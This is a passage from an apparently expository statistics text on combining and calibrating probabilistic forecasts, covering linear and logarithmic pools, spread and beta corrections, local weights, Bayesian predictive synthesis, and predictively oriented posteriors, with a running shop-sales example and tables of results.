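Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs, but the forecasts were no better. Bhide and colleagues argue that the spread weights represent the uncertainty about the models more faithfully. Ten test counties are too few to reveal a small gain in accuracy. The flood and wildfire log scores are so low that the mixtures gave almost no probability to some of the losses that occurred. This points to a problem that weights cannot fix, because a mixture can give an outcome no more probability than its most favourable member does. Better programs would probably help more than better weights,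 and these came from Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a fairly small model from 2024.

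## Combined forecasts that are too wide, and weights that change

BMA and stacking set the weights differently, but both produce a linear pool. In the example with eight wrong models, the best such pool had a variance of 1.24, compared with a true variance of 1. The only way to remove the excess was to put all the weight on a single model with the wrong centre.

### Where the extra spread comes from

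Suppose forecast $k$ has mean $\mu_k$, variance $\sigma_k^2$ and weight $w_k$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the weighted average of the means. The variance of the pool is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 ,$$

the average variance plus the variance between the means. An equal pool of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) therefore has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. A forecaster can average the quantiles instead. The 90 per cent quantiles of the two forecasts are 0.28 and 2.28, and their average, 1.28, is the 90 per cent quantile of N(0, 1). The same happens at every level, so the result is N(0, 1).

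The right width depends on why the two forecasts differ. If one forecast is right and nobody knows which, the variance of 2 is correct. If both have the right spread and their centres differ only through small estimation errors that cancel, N(0, 1) is about right. If the forecasts are independent measurements of one quantity and nothing else is known about it, the correct combination is N(0, ½), which is narrower than either.

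Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide whenever the forecasts differ. Their proof uses the probability integral transform, the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome. For a calibrated forecast, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. If a forecast is too wide, outcomes fall near its middle too often and the variance is lower. The pool's value is the weighted average of its members' values. Averaging variables with equal variances gives a smaller variance unless they are perfectly correlated, so the pool's variance is below 1/12.

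The same averaging helps when the members are overconfident. Their probability integral transform values pile up near 0 and 1, with a variance above 1/12, and pooling lowers that variance towards 1/12. For example, if outcomes follow N(0, 2), then N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) are both too narrow, but their equally weighted pool has exactly the right variance. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps to explain why linear pools do well in practice, where overconfident forecasts are common.

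Suppose the shop's sales are 100 plus three independent effects, from the weather, local events and chance, each normal with mean zero and standard deviation 10. One forecaster knows the weather effect, W, and forecasts N(100 + W, 200). Another knows the events effect, E, and forecasts N(100 + E, 200). Both forecasts are calibrated.

| Forecast | Centre | Its own variance, on average | Variance of its actual errors | Expected negative log score |
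|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 100 + W or 100 + E | 200 | 200 | 4.07 |
| Linear pool | 100 + (W + E)/2 | 250 | 150 | 3.99 |
| Average of the quantiles | 100 + (W + E)/2 | 200 | 150 | 3.94 |
| Average of the quantiles, narrowed | 100 + (W + E)/2 | 150 | 150 | 3.92 |
| One forecaster who knows both | 100 + W + E | 100 | 100 | 3.72 |

The linear pool is much too wide but still beats either forecaster. Correcting its width gains 0.07, while combining the two forecasters' information gains 0.27.

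### Ways to narrow a pool

The spread-adjusted linear pool rescales each member around its own median $m_k$ before averaging:

$$G(y) = \sum_k w_k\, F_k\!\left(m_k + \frac{y - m_k}{c}\right).$$

A value of $c$ below 1 narrows the members and a value above 1 widens them, but the adjustment cannot reduce the distance between their medians. For example, with N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the pool shrinks towards two spikes at −1 and 1 as $c$ approaches zero, and its variance never falls below 1. The method therefore suits members whose centres are close together compared with their widths. Gneiting and Ranjan favour it when the members are symmetric with a single peak, because one parameter is easy to interpret.

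The beta-transformed linear pool changes the pooled cumulative probabilities instead:

$$G(y) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\!\left(\sum_k w_k F_k(y)\right),$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ nothing changes. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, a cumulative probability of 0.10 becomes 0.028 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.972, so the distribution narrows. Unequal values also shift it, which corrects a bias. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that, for continuous forecasts covering the same range as the outcomes, some $\alpha$ and $\beta$ always bring the variance of the transform to 1/12. That gives the right spread on average, which is a weaker property than calibration.

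Quantile averaging combines forecasts as $Q(p) = \sum_k w_k Q_k(p)$, where $Q_k(p)$ is member $k$'s quantile at level $p$. For normal forecasts, the standard deviation of the result is the weighted average of the members' standard deviations, so differences between their centres do not widen it. This suits members that have the right spread but whose centres differ because of estimation error. It works poorly for overconfident members, because the combined forecast is about as narrow as theirs.

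Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, propose a Gaussian pool with two extra parameters:

$$G(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k\, \Phi^{-1}(F_k(y)) - m}{s}\right).$$

For normal forecasts of equal spread, setting $m = 0$ and $s = 1$ gives the average of the quantiles. The narrowed row in the table has $s = 0.87$.

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities instead of adding them:

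$$g(y) \propto \prod_k f_k(y)^{w_k}.$$

Like averaging quantiles, an equally weighted logarithmic pool turns N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) into N(0, 1), but it favours the narrower member when the spreads differ. For two equally weighted normal forecasts with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the combined variance is 5 with a linear pool, 4 with averaged quantiles and 1.8 with a logarithmic pool. If any member gives an outcome zero density, so does the logarithmic pool. If the weights sum to one, updating every member on the same new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The logarithmic pool therefore suits members that will be updated on the same evidence and that rule outcomes out only with good reason. Giving each member a weight of one produces N(0, ½), as combining two independent measurements would, but counts any shared evidence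 twice.

Gneiting and Ranjan compared the pools on three problems, choosing every parameter to maximise the log score on past forecasts. The table gives the average log score on new data, where higher is better.

| Problem | Best member | Linear pool | Spread-adjusted | Beta-transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, three forecasters | −1.992 | −1.922 | −1.892 | −1.886 |
| Seattle maximum temperature | −2.041 | −2.010 | −1.961 | −1.960 |
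| Daily S&P 500 returns | 3.458 | 3.469 | 3.470 | 3.470 |

The simulation resembles the shop example, with three forecasters who share one fact and each hold another of their own. The linear pool's transform had a variance of 0.066, against 0.084 for the beta-transformed pool. The Seattle forecasts came from eight runs of a weather model, each started from a different weather centre's data, and the fitted $c$ was 0.77. The weather method called BMA scored −1.963 there without a separate correction, because it estimates the members' spread together with the weights. For the S&P 500, $c$ was 0.94, so there was little excess width to remove. A single model that combined the features of the two member models scored 3.473, slightly better than any pool.

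These corrections need enough past forecasts to estimate their parameters. Cunen and colleagues simulated the date of the first hard freeze, with two sources that each had information about one of two effects. With 1,000 training years, the beta and Gaussian pools were calibrated and the linear pool was too wide. With 20 training years, the beta and Gaussian pools with three parameters were too narrow. Replacing the outer Φ with the distribution function of a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, largely corrected the Gaussian pool. When one source had much less information than the other and there were only 20 training years, every combination did worse than the better source alone.

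### Pushing event probabilities away from one half

Averaging has a similar effect on the probabilities of yes-or-no events. Suppose the two forecasters must give the probability that the shop sells more than 100 units. The weather forecaster says 70 per cent because W is about +7.4, and the events forecaster says 70 per cent because E is about +7.4. Their average is 70 per cent, but anyone who knew both effects would say 93 per cent. Each forecaster stays closer to one half because she doesn't know the other effect, and averaging their probabilities doesn't correct for this.

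Extremising moves the pooled probability away from one half. One version uses the normal quantile function,

$$\hat p = \Phi\!\left(a \sum_k w_k\, \Phi^{-1}(p_k)\right), \qquad a > 1 .$$

Gneiting and Ranjan derive the exact rule for combining two forecasters with independent information. In the shop's case, it gives each forecaster a weight of 1.41, equivalent to equal weights with $a = 2.83$. The beta transform also works on event probabilities. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, it raises a probability of 70 per cent to 78 per cent.

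The right amount of extremising depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both had seen only the weather report, 70 per cent would already be correct and any extremising would make the forecast overconfident. The person combining the forecasts therefore has to estimate $a$ from past forecasts of similar events by similar people.

### Weights that follow time and conditions

Constant weights assume that the models' relative skill stays the same. If the forecaster expects it to drift, she can discount old forecasts and choose the weights that maximise

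$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^{\,T-t} \log \sum_k w_k\, p_{tk},$$

where $p_{tk}$ is the density that model $k$ gave to the outcome in period $t$. With $\delta = 0.95$, a forecast from 14 weeks ago counts about half as much as the latest one. The weights then react faster but rest on less data.

A model's skill can also depend on changing conditions. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lerch, 2017) describes a simple rule for forecasting wind speed. The forecaster uses a truncated normal distribution when the median of the weather model's runs is below a threshold, and a log-normal distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, when it is above. This moves all the weight from one distribution to the other at the threshold, and finding the threshold requires refitting the models at many candidate values.

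Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren (2021), in *Local prediction pools*, make the change gradual. The forecaster first picks pooling variables, $z$, which she thinks affect the models' accuracy. Before each forecast she finds the past cases whose conditions lay within a distance $\rho$ of today's, and weights each model by its log score on those cases alone:

$$w_k(z) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{i \text{ near } z} \log p_k(y_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\sum_{i \text{ near } z} \log p_j(y_i)\big)} .$$

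This is the pseudo-BMA formula restricted to similar cases. If there are none, the weights are equal.

In the shop example, suppose festivals raise sales by 20 and the weather is normal. The expected negative log score in a festival week is then 4.82 for the weather forecaster and 3.82 for the events forecaster. After three such weeks, the events forecaster typically has 95 per cent of the weight for the next festival, while the weights for ordinary weeks stay close to equal.

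A small $\rho$ leaves few cases to average, while a large one includes irrelevant cases. If $\rho$ is so large that every case counts, the weights concentrate on one model, as in pseudo-BMA. Oelrich and colleagues chose $\rho$ at each step by its past performance. They also tested a local version of stacking, which optimises the weights on the similar cases only. The table gives total log scores.

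| Target | Equal weights | Optimised constant weights | Local stacking | Local score weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interest rate, 37 quarters | 34.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| US GDP growth, 37 quarters | −31.4 | −28.9 | −27.6 | −28.2 |
| US inflation, 37 quarters | −20.4 | −23.3 | −19.5 | −16.1 |
| Daily bike rentals, 330 days | 93.2 | 123.1 | 137.8 | 125.8 |

Local weights clearly beat constant ones for inflation, as did local stacking for bike rentals. For the interest rate and GDP growth, the differences are about one unit, too small to show which method is better. For inflation, the constant weights were almost entirely on the model with the best overall record, while the local pools gave more weight to a tree-based model in conditions where it had done well.

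The number of past forecasts needed grows quickly with the number of pooling variables. Oelrich and colleagues used only four of their eight candidate variables for the US data because they had about 150 past forecasts. Oelrich and Villani (2024), in *Modeling local predictive ability with power-transformed Gaussian process regression*, replace the fixed distance with a smooth statistical model of each forecaster's accuracy. On the bike data, this model captured the tree-based forecaster's poor performance on Thanksgiving and Christmas. Its predictions of the next day's log score had a better median score than a running average but a much worse mean, because they were usually more accurate but occasionally very wrong.

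### Bayesian predictive synthesis

All these methods treat a forecast as a distribution to be averaged or reshaped. Bayesian predictive synthesis treats it as data about the outcome, in the way a doctor treats a test result. The approach builds on work by Christian Genest and Mark Schervish from 1985, and it has five steps:

1. Each forecaster $k$ supplies a density $h_k$.
2. The person combining the forecasts represents each one by an unknown number $x_k$ with distribution $h_k$.
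3. She chooses a synthesis function $\alpha(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_K, \theta)$, which is her distribution for the outcome if she knew those numbers.
4. She puts a prior on the parameters θ and updates it with past forecasts and outcomes.
5. She averages the synthesis function over the forecasts and over the posterior for θ:

$$p(y) = \int\!\!\int \alpha(y \mid x, \theta) \prod_k h_k(x_k)\; p(\theta \mid \text{past})\, dx\, d\theta .$$

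If the synthesis function sets $y$ equal to $x_k$ with probability $w_k$, the result is a linear pool. A common alternative is a regression,

$$y = \theta_0 + \sum_k \theta_k x_k + \nu, \qquad \nu \sim \mathrm{N}(0, v).$$

The constant $\theta_0$ corrects a shared bias. The coefficients need not sum to one. She estimates them jointly, so the combination does not double-count two forecasters who make the same errors. The coefficients can also drift over time.

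The regression form can make the combined forecast too wide, as the shop example shows. Coefficients of 1 on both forecasters give the right centre, 100 + W + E, but each $x_k$ has a variance of 200, so the combined variance is at least 400 when it should be 100. The best compromise is a coefficient of 0.65 on each, with an expected negative log score of 3.85. This is better than the narrowed average's 3.92 but worse than the 3.72 that an ordinary regression of sales on the two forecast means would achieve.

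*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, February 2026) adapts the regression form to surveys whose participants change from round to round. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and many skip rounds or stop replying for years. If the bank averages whoever replies, the combined uncertainty can change abruptly because one cautious forecaster missed a round.

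Their method keeps an absent forecaster in the model as an unobserved $x_k$ and infers her likely forecast from the others. Suppose two forecasters have coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3, and the prior gives their forecasts equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. If the second drops out, the first one's coefficient rises to 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.67. The remaining 0.03 is multiplied by the forecast the second was expected to make and added to the constant. The combined variance increases because there is less information. When a forecaster joins, the other parameters adjust so that her arrival alone does not change the combined forecast.

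Johnson and colleagues tested this on one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 16 regular participants, using 42 quarters to start the model and 57 to evaluate it. The synthesis had a root mean squared error 7 to 8 per cent lower than equal weights and a total log score 32 to 33 units higher. Filling gaps with each forecaster's last reply lowered the log score by 8 units. The gains came mostly during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and the synthesis fell behind equal weights for part of the quieter years before. The comparison left out standard synthesis, which requires a fixed panel, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rules for absences and how much from the regression itself.

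Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, published in October, let the weights depend on the value being forecast. One model may describe ordinary outcomes well and another the extremes. Their synthesis function is a mixture,

$$\alpha(y \mid x, \theta) = w_0(x)\, h_0(y) + \sum_k w_k(x)\, \mathrm{N}(y;\, x_k - \beta_k,\, \tau_k^2),$$

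where $\beta_k$ corrects forecaster $k$'s bias, $\tau_k^2$ adds uncertainty that she left out, and $h_0$ is a wide fallback distribution for outcomes that none of the forecasters foresaw. The weights are

$$w_k(x) = \frac{e^{\eta_k(x_k)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{\eta_j(x_j)}},$$

with each $\eta_k$ a linear or quadratic function of $x_k$. An earlier version by Johnson and West used bell-shaped weights, each with a fixed maximum. Matano and Irie show that those weights tend to become nearly constant when the data determine their width.

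They simulated two problems with two forecasters each. In the first, one forecaster is correct in the centre of the distribution and the other in the tails. In the second, one is more useful below zero and the other above it, and both have the wrong centre and spread. The table gives average log scores on 10,000 new outcomes after fitting to 10, 100 or 1,000 outcomes.

| Method | Centre and tails: 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Below and above zero: 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
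|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −2.651 | −2.644 | −2.645 | −2.224 | −2.206 | −2.191 |
| Optimised constant weights | −2.500 | −2.486 | −2.499 | −2.209 | −2.097 | −2.069 |
| Separate weights for each region | −3.048 | −2.498 | −2.473 | −2.080 | −1.907 | −1.846 |
| Synthesis, bell-shaped weights | −2.626 | −2.529 | −2.501 | −1.995 | −1.905 | −1.828 |
| Synthesis, quadratic weights | −2.531 | −2.482 | −2.469 | −1.948 | −1.869 | −1.823 |

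Each cell comes from one replication. Equal weights involve no estimation, so the 0.03 variation in their score across the columns on the second problem is sampling noise. With 10 outcomes, a different draw could easily change the order of methods with similar scores. The large gaps are more trustworthy. On the second problem, synthesis beats optimised constant weights by about 0.25 at every sample size. Most of that gain does not depend on the new weights, because the bell-shaped version, whose weights barely vary, scores within 0.01 of the quadratic one after 1,000 outcomes. On the first problem, where the forecasters need no correction, the new weights gain only 0.03.

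Matano and Irie also used real forecasts of revenue at two cinemas, where one expert gave five quantiles for each programme. Quadratic weights had a better average log score than a normal distribution fitted to the quantiles, −0.047 against −0.059 at one cinema and −0.213 against −0.325 at the other. Over the 26 and 21 programmes forecast, the total gains are 0.3 and 2.4. Both are below the difference of 4 that McLatchie and Vehtari suggest before treating one model as better than another.

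## Fitting a single model to predictive loss

The methods so far combine forecasts from models already fitted, usually by Bayes' rule. A forecaster with only one model can use predictive loss to fit it. This matters most when the model is misspecified, because Bayes' rule then settles on a single parameter value even if a spread of values would forecast better.

### Why more data does not widen the forecast

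Suppose the shop's weekly sales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, but the shopkeeper's model fixes the standard deviation at 10 and leaves only the long-run mean, θ, to estimate. The table shows her forecasts with a flat prior.

| Distribution of θ | Standard deviation of θ | Standard deviation of the forecast | Expected negative log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior after 4 weeks | 5 | 11.2 | 5.33 |
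| Posterior after 100 weeks | 1 | 10.05 | 5.23 |
| Posterior after 10,000 weeks | 0.1 | 10.0 | 5.22 |
| Normal, mean 100, variance 300 | 17.3 | 20 | 4.41 |

In the last row, the forecast variance is 300 + 100 = 400, which is correct. Bayes' rule moves away from this distribution as data accumulate. Its posterior is the distribution Q over θ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \int \log p(y_i \mid \theta)\, Q(d\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi),$$

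where Π is the prior. The integral scores each value of θ separately and then averages the scores. If Q has mean 100 and variance v, its average loss is v/200 a week higher than that of θ = 100 alone, so spread only adds to the loss. The divergence from the prior is the only term that favours spread, and its influence fades as n grows. In general, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the posterior concentrates around the parameter value whose distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true one.

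### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

The Gibbs posterior that Wadsworth and Niemi put on model weights, also called a generalised Bayes posterior, can fit the parameters of a single model too:

$$\pi_n(\theta) \propto \exp\Big\{-\eta \sum_{i=1}^n S(P_\theta, y_i)\Big\}\, \pi(\theta).$$

Here $S(P_\theta, y_i)$ is the loss of the forecast with parameter θ, and η and π are again the learning rate and the prior. Using the negative log score as the loss, with η = 1, gives Bayes' rule.

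Suppose the shop uses its forecast only to place orders, and a unit short costs three times as much as a unit left over. The model's 75 per cent quantile is θ + 6.7. With plenty of data, Bayes' rule gives θ = 100 and an order of 106.7, with an expected cost of 27.0. If S is the cost of the order, the Gibbs posterior concentrates near θ = 106.7 instead. The order is then 113.5, the true 75 per cent quantile, and the expected cost falls to 25.4. But the centre of the forecast is now too high, so it overestimates average sales.

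Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, applied this idea to the 23,000 annual series of the M4 forecasting competition. They fitted an exponential smoothing model to the competition's score for prediction intervals. On that score, it almost always beat the same model fitted by maximum likelihood, and in many cases it beat the competition's four top-ranked methods.

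A Gibbs posterior still concentrates on one value of θ, and changing η does not prevent this. With the log score and η = 1/4, the shopkeeper's posterior correctly reflects her uncertainty about the long-run mean, but after 100 weeks the forecast's standard deviation is only 10.2. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) also finds that generalised Bayes does not solve every problem with misspecified models.

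### When tuning to a particular score pays

*Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, which also compared pools tuned to different scores, tested the same idea on single models. The researchers simulated daily financial returns with changing volatility and shocks from a Student's t distribution with 3, 10 or 30 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The forecasting model assumed normal shocks and let volatility depend only on the previous day's return. The researchers fitted its three parameters to 1,000 days of data and forecast the next day, then added that day to the data and refitted, repeating this until they had 5,000 forecasts.

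They repeated this with six scores as the fitting target: the log score, the CRPS, and censored log scores for the lowest and highest 10 and 20 per cent of returns. For a tail region A, the censored log score is

$$S_A(P, y) = \begin{cases} \log p(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is in } A, \\ \log P(\text{outcome outside } A) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It rewards an accurate density inside the tail, while only the total probability outside the tail affects the score. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

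| Model fitted to | 3 degrees of freedom: log score | Lowest 10% | Highest 10% | 30 degrees of freedom: log score | Lowest 10% | Highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −2.335 | −0.568 | −0.574 | −2.532 | −0.525 | −0.501 |
| Lowest 10% | −2.752 | −0.520 | −0.960 | −2.563 | −0.524 | −0.525 |
| Highest 10% | −2.736 | −0.957 | −0.513 | −2.553 | −0.540 | −0.500 |

When the model was badly wrong, fitting it to one tail improved the score on that tail by 0.05 to 0.06 per forecast, but worsened the score on the other tail and the log score by about 0.4 each. When the model was nearly right, the improvement was 0.001. When it was exactly right, fitting to the log score gave the best or tied-best result on all six measures, including the tail scores.

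Even in the heavy-tailed case, a standard test needed more than 1,500 forecasts to show that each tail fit beat the log-score fit in the tail it was tuned for. Few forecasters have that many, so they would have to use what they know about the model's faults to decide whether to tune it.

Tuning a bad model is not always worthwhile. When the researchers fixed the model's mean at zero, fitting it to the lowest 10 per cent gave a score of −0.565 in that tail, compared with −0.568 from fitting it to the log score. With a free mean, the model could shift its whole distribution towards large losses.

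### Judging the averaged forecast

A predictively oriented posterior, or PrO posterior, reverses the order of averaging and scoring. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, define it as

$$Q_n = \arg\min_Q \Big\{ \frac{\lambda_n}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n S(P_Q, y_i) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi) \Big\}, \qquad P_Q = \int P_\theta\, Q(d\theta),$$

where $\lambda_n$ is a learning rate. The loss now applies to the mixture $P_Q$, the forecast that the shopkeeper will actually issue. If Q is normal with mean 100 and variance v, the expected negative log score is $\tfrac12\log(100+v) + 200/(100+v)$ plus a constant. This is lowest at v = 300, the value that makes the forecast correct.

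*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) extends the method to models of unknown curves. In one example, the observations come from two different curves, and no variable records which curve each one came from. The usual posterior concentrates on a compromise curve between the two, while the PrO posterior gives probability to both.

Each value of θ defines a complete forecast distribution, so choosing Q resembles stacking infinitely many models. In the example with eight wrong models, which had no parameters to estimate, stacking was the same as a PrO posterior without the KL term. When models do have parameters to estimate, stacking needs left-out observations, but a single value of θ needs no fitting, so the PrO posterior scores all the data directly. It can still overfit because Q is free to vary, and the KL term limits this by keeping Q close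 to the prior. Without that term, the log score gives nonparametric maximum likelihood, which can put all the probability on a few separate points.

McLatchie and colleagues prove three results for large samples of independent observations, with $\lambda_n$ growing roughly as $\sqrt n$:

- If the model is right, the expected loss of the PrO forecast exceeds that of the Gibbs forecast by at most a multiple of $\log n/\sqrt n$.
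- If some mixture over θ beats every single value, the PrO forecast has a strictly lower expected loss than the Gibbs forecast and approaches the best mixture at the same rate.
- If some mixture equals the true distribution, as in the shop, the PrO forecast converges to it, and with the log score its prediction intervals reach their stated coverage.

The theorem multiplies $\log n/\sqrt n$, which is 0.46 for 100 observations and 0.09 for 10,000, by an unknown number, so it is of little use for small samples. The method also cannot narrow a forecast. If the shop's true standard deviation were 5, the model with θ = 100 would already be too wide, and every mixture would be wider still.

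One simulation shows how a mixture can recover the true label probabilities. Each of 1,000 points in a square has a label of 0 or 1. The label is always 0 in the top-left quarter, always 1 in the bottom-right, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the other two. A logistic regression has one straight boundary and cannot represent this. An equal mixture of two steep regressions can, if one splits left from right and the other top from bottom, because they agree in the first two quarters and disagree in the others. The PrO posterior found such a mixture, while the Bayesian posterior concentrated on a single boundary.

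On real data, they predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at several wavelengths. Bayesian intervals with stated levels above 90 per cent were overconfident. The PrO intervals had much better coverage, and the PrO forecast had a lower cross-validated negative log score.

### Sampling from the PrO posterior

The PrO posterior has no explicit density, because the score of each θ depends on all of Q. Early samplers simulated the movement of interacting parameter values, called particles. Users had to choose the step size and the number of particles with little guidance.

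McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, show that for a fixed number of particles, m, the cloud settles into a distribution with an explicit density:

$$q(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m) \propto \exp\Big\{ -\frac{m\lambda_n}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n S\Big(\frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m P_{\theta_j},\, y_i\Big) \Big\} \prod_{j=1}^m \pi(\theta_j).$$

Standard simulation software can sample from this, and pooling the particles approximates the PrO posterior. The extra expected loss from using m particles shrinks in proportion to 1/m. With the log score, and if $\alpha = m\lambda_n/n$ is a whole number, a faster sampler repeats two steps:

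1. Make α copies of each observation and distribute them at random among the particles, with probabilities proportional to the density each particle gives the observation.
2. Update each particle by Bayes' rule, using only the copies it received.

The particles can be updated in parallel. The paper tests the sampler on crime counts from 85 French regions in the 1830s. With 256 particles, a general-purpose sampler took about four hours to produce 4,000 draws, and the new sampler took about two minutes. With 16 particles, the new sampler took about as long as an ordinary Bayesian fit, and the PrO forecasts already had significantly better leave-one-out log scores.

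### A Kalman filter that allows for a wrong model

Two minutes is too long for a system that tracks a moving object. Such systems often use a Kalman filter, which predicts a hidden quantity, such as position, and corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule after each noisy measurement. Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, replace the correction with a PrO update and keep the result normal. If the predicted position has mean $\tilde m$ and variance $\tilde P$, and the measurement y has noise variance R, the new mean m and variance P minimise

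$$\frac12\left[ \frac{P}{\tilde P} + \frac{(m-\tilde m)^2}{\tilde P} + \log\frac{P+R}{P} + \frac{(y-m)^2}{P+R} \right].$$

Suppose both filters assume that an object stays still. They estimate its position as 0 with variance 1, and the measurement noise also has variance 1. The object then jumps to 5, and the next four measurements are all 5.

| Measurement | Kalman estimate | Kalman variance | PrO estimate | PrO variance |
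|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The Kalman filter's variance falls on a fixed schedule, regardless of the measurements. The PrO filter's estimate moves less after the first surprising measurement, but its uncertainty grows, so later measurements move the estimate further.

Shen and colleagues simulated the tracking of an object in two dimensions 500 times. The PrO filter did better than the other filters when the assumed motion was wrong, especially when the object made sudden manoeuvres. When the only problem was occasional extreme measurements, a filter that gives surprising measurements less weight had the lowest error. The PrO filter needs no tuning, but it ran 10 to 20 times slower than the Kalman filter.

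### Objections

The scale of the loss is arbitrary in a Gibbs posterior. If the shopkeeper records her costs in pence instead of pounds without changing η, the standard deviation of her posterior for θ shrinks to about a tenth of its original value. Jewson notes that the log score avoids this problem because probability densities must integrate to one, while other losses need calibration.

Interval coverage can be sensitive to the learning rate. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) multiplied a calibrated learning rate by factors from 0.25 to 4. Lower rates made the intervals too wide, and higher ones made them cover the truth far too rarely. The rate is usually chosen to give correct coverage, which requires fitting the model to many resampled data sets at many candidate rates. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors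 via Dirichlet Reweighting*, reduces this computation by reweighting draws. Baek, Aquino and Mukherjee (2022), in *Generalized Bayes Approach to Inverse Problems with Model Misspecification*, use leave-one-out predictions to choose both the rate and the loss, which suits a forecaster better than coverage of a parameter.

The PrO posterior also has a learning rate, $\lambda_n$, but the shop's forecast is not very sensitive to it. With 100 weeks of typical sales, a normal Q and a prior standard deviation of 50 for θ, the forecast's standard deviation is 20.1 when $\lambda_n$ is 100 and 21.2 when $\lambda_n$ is 10.

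A more basic objection is that a PrO posterior no longer describes beliefs about the parameter. After 1,000 weeks the shopkeeper knows the long-run mean to within about 0.6, yet the PrO standard deviation for θ stays near 17. She needs a different analysis to find out whether average sales have risen. McLatchie and colleagues also point out that she must return to all the data when a new observation arrives, whereas Bayes' rule would let her update the old posterior with that observation alone.

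The spread can mislead a forecaster too. If she forecasts total sales over four independent weeks by drawing one θ for all four, the total has a standard deviation of 72 instead of the correct 40. To get 40, she has to draw a new θ for each week, which is right only if the model's errors are unrelated from week to week.

The spread of the PrO posterior also needs careful interpretation. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 golf putts, with distance as the only predictor. The PrO posterior had two peaks, which they suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. But each putt either succeeds or fails, so a mixture of two curves gives the same success probabilities as a single curve of a different shape. Without knowing who hit each putt, we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

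Finally, improving the model may work better than tuning it to the loss. If the shopkeeper estimates the standard deviation along with the mean, ordinary Bayes gives the correct forecast. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* reports a similar result for 3,560 daily S&P 500 returns. A model with constant volatility had an average censored score of −0.475 for the lowest 10 per cent of returns, and tuning it to that tail raised the score to −0.403. A model with changing volatility scored −0.359 when fitted to the log score and −0.337 when tuned to the tail.

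Jewson accepts that a better model would remove many of the problems, but does not favour one that needs too much computation or loses the structure that makes a simple model interpretable. In an example from nuclear physics, the 2026 sampling paper fits a simplified model to the angles at which neutrons scatter off calcium, because an exact model would have to track 41 interacting particles and would take too much computation. The Bayesian 68 per cent intervals covered only half of the measurements, and the PrO posterior gave a much more realistic spread.

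## Why averaging helps, and why equal weights are hard to beat

Averaging several forecasts can reduce the loss without changing the models. Suppose one forecaster predicts that the shop will sell 96 units, another predicts 108, and it sells 100. Their squared errors are 16 and 64. The average of the two forecasts is 102, which has a squared error of 4.

### Error minus disagreement

For squared error, the gain follows from an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994. If $\bar f$ is the average of the forecasts $f_k$, with weights $w_k$ that sum to one, then

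$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \sum_k w_k (f_k - y)^2 - \sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar f)^2 .$$

The first sum is the members' average squared error, and the second measures how much they disagree. In the example, these are 40 and 36, so the average forecast has a squared error of 4. If the forecasts had been 104 and 108, the individual errors would have been just as large, but the disagreement would have been only 4, so the average forecast would have had a squared error of 36.

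The average therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, though it can do worse than the best of them. In the second case, for example, the forecast of 104 had a squared error of only 16, lower than that of the average. The identity holds only for squared error. The average of 104 and 108 has the same absolute error as its members have on average, because both forecasts are too high.

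John Bates and Clive Granger started the modern study of forecast combination in 1969 with two forecasts of airline passenger miles for each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the example. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had a mean squared error of 150. The mean of the two individual errors is 192, so averaging forecasts that disagreed reduced the error by 42. More than half of that reduction came from July, when one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low.

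### The limit set by correlated errors

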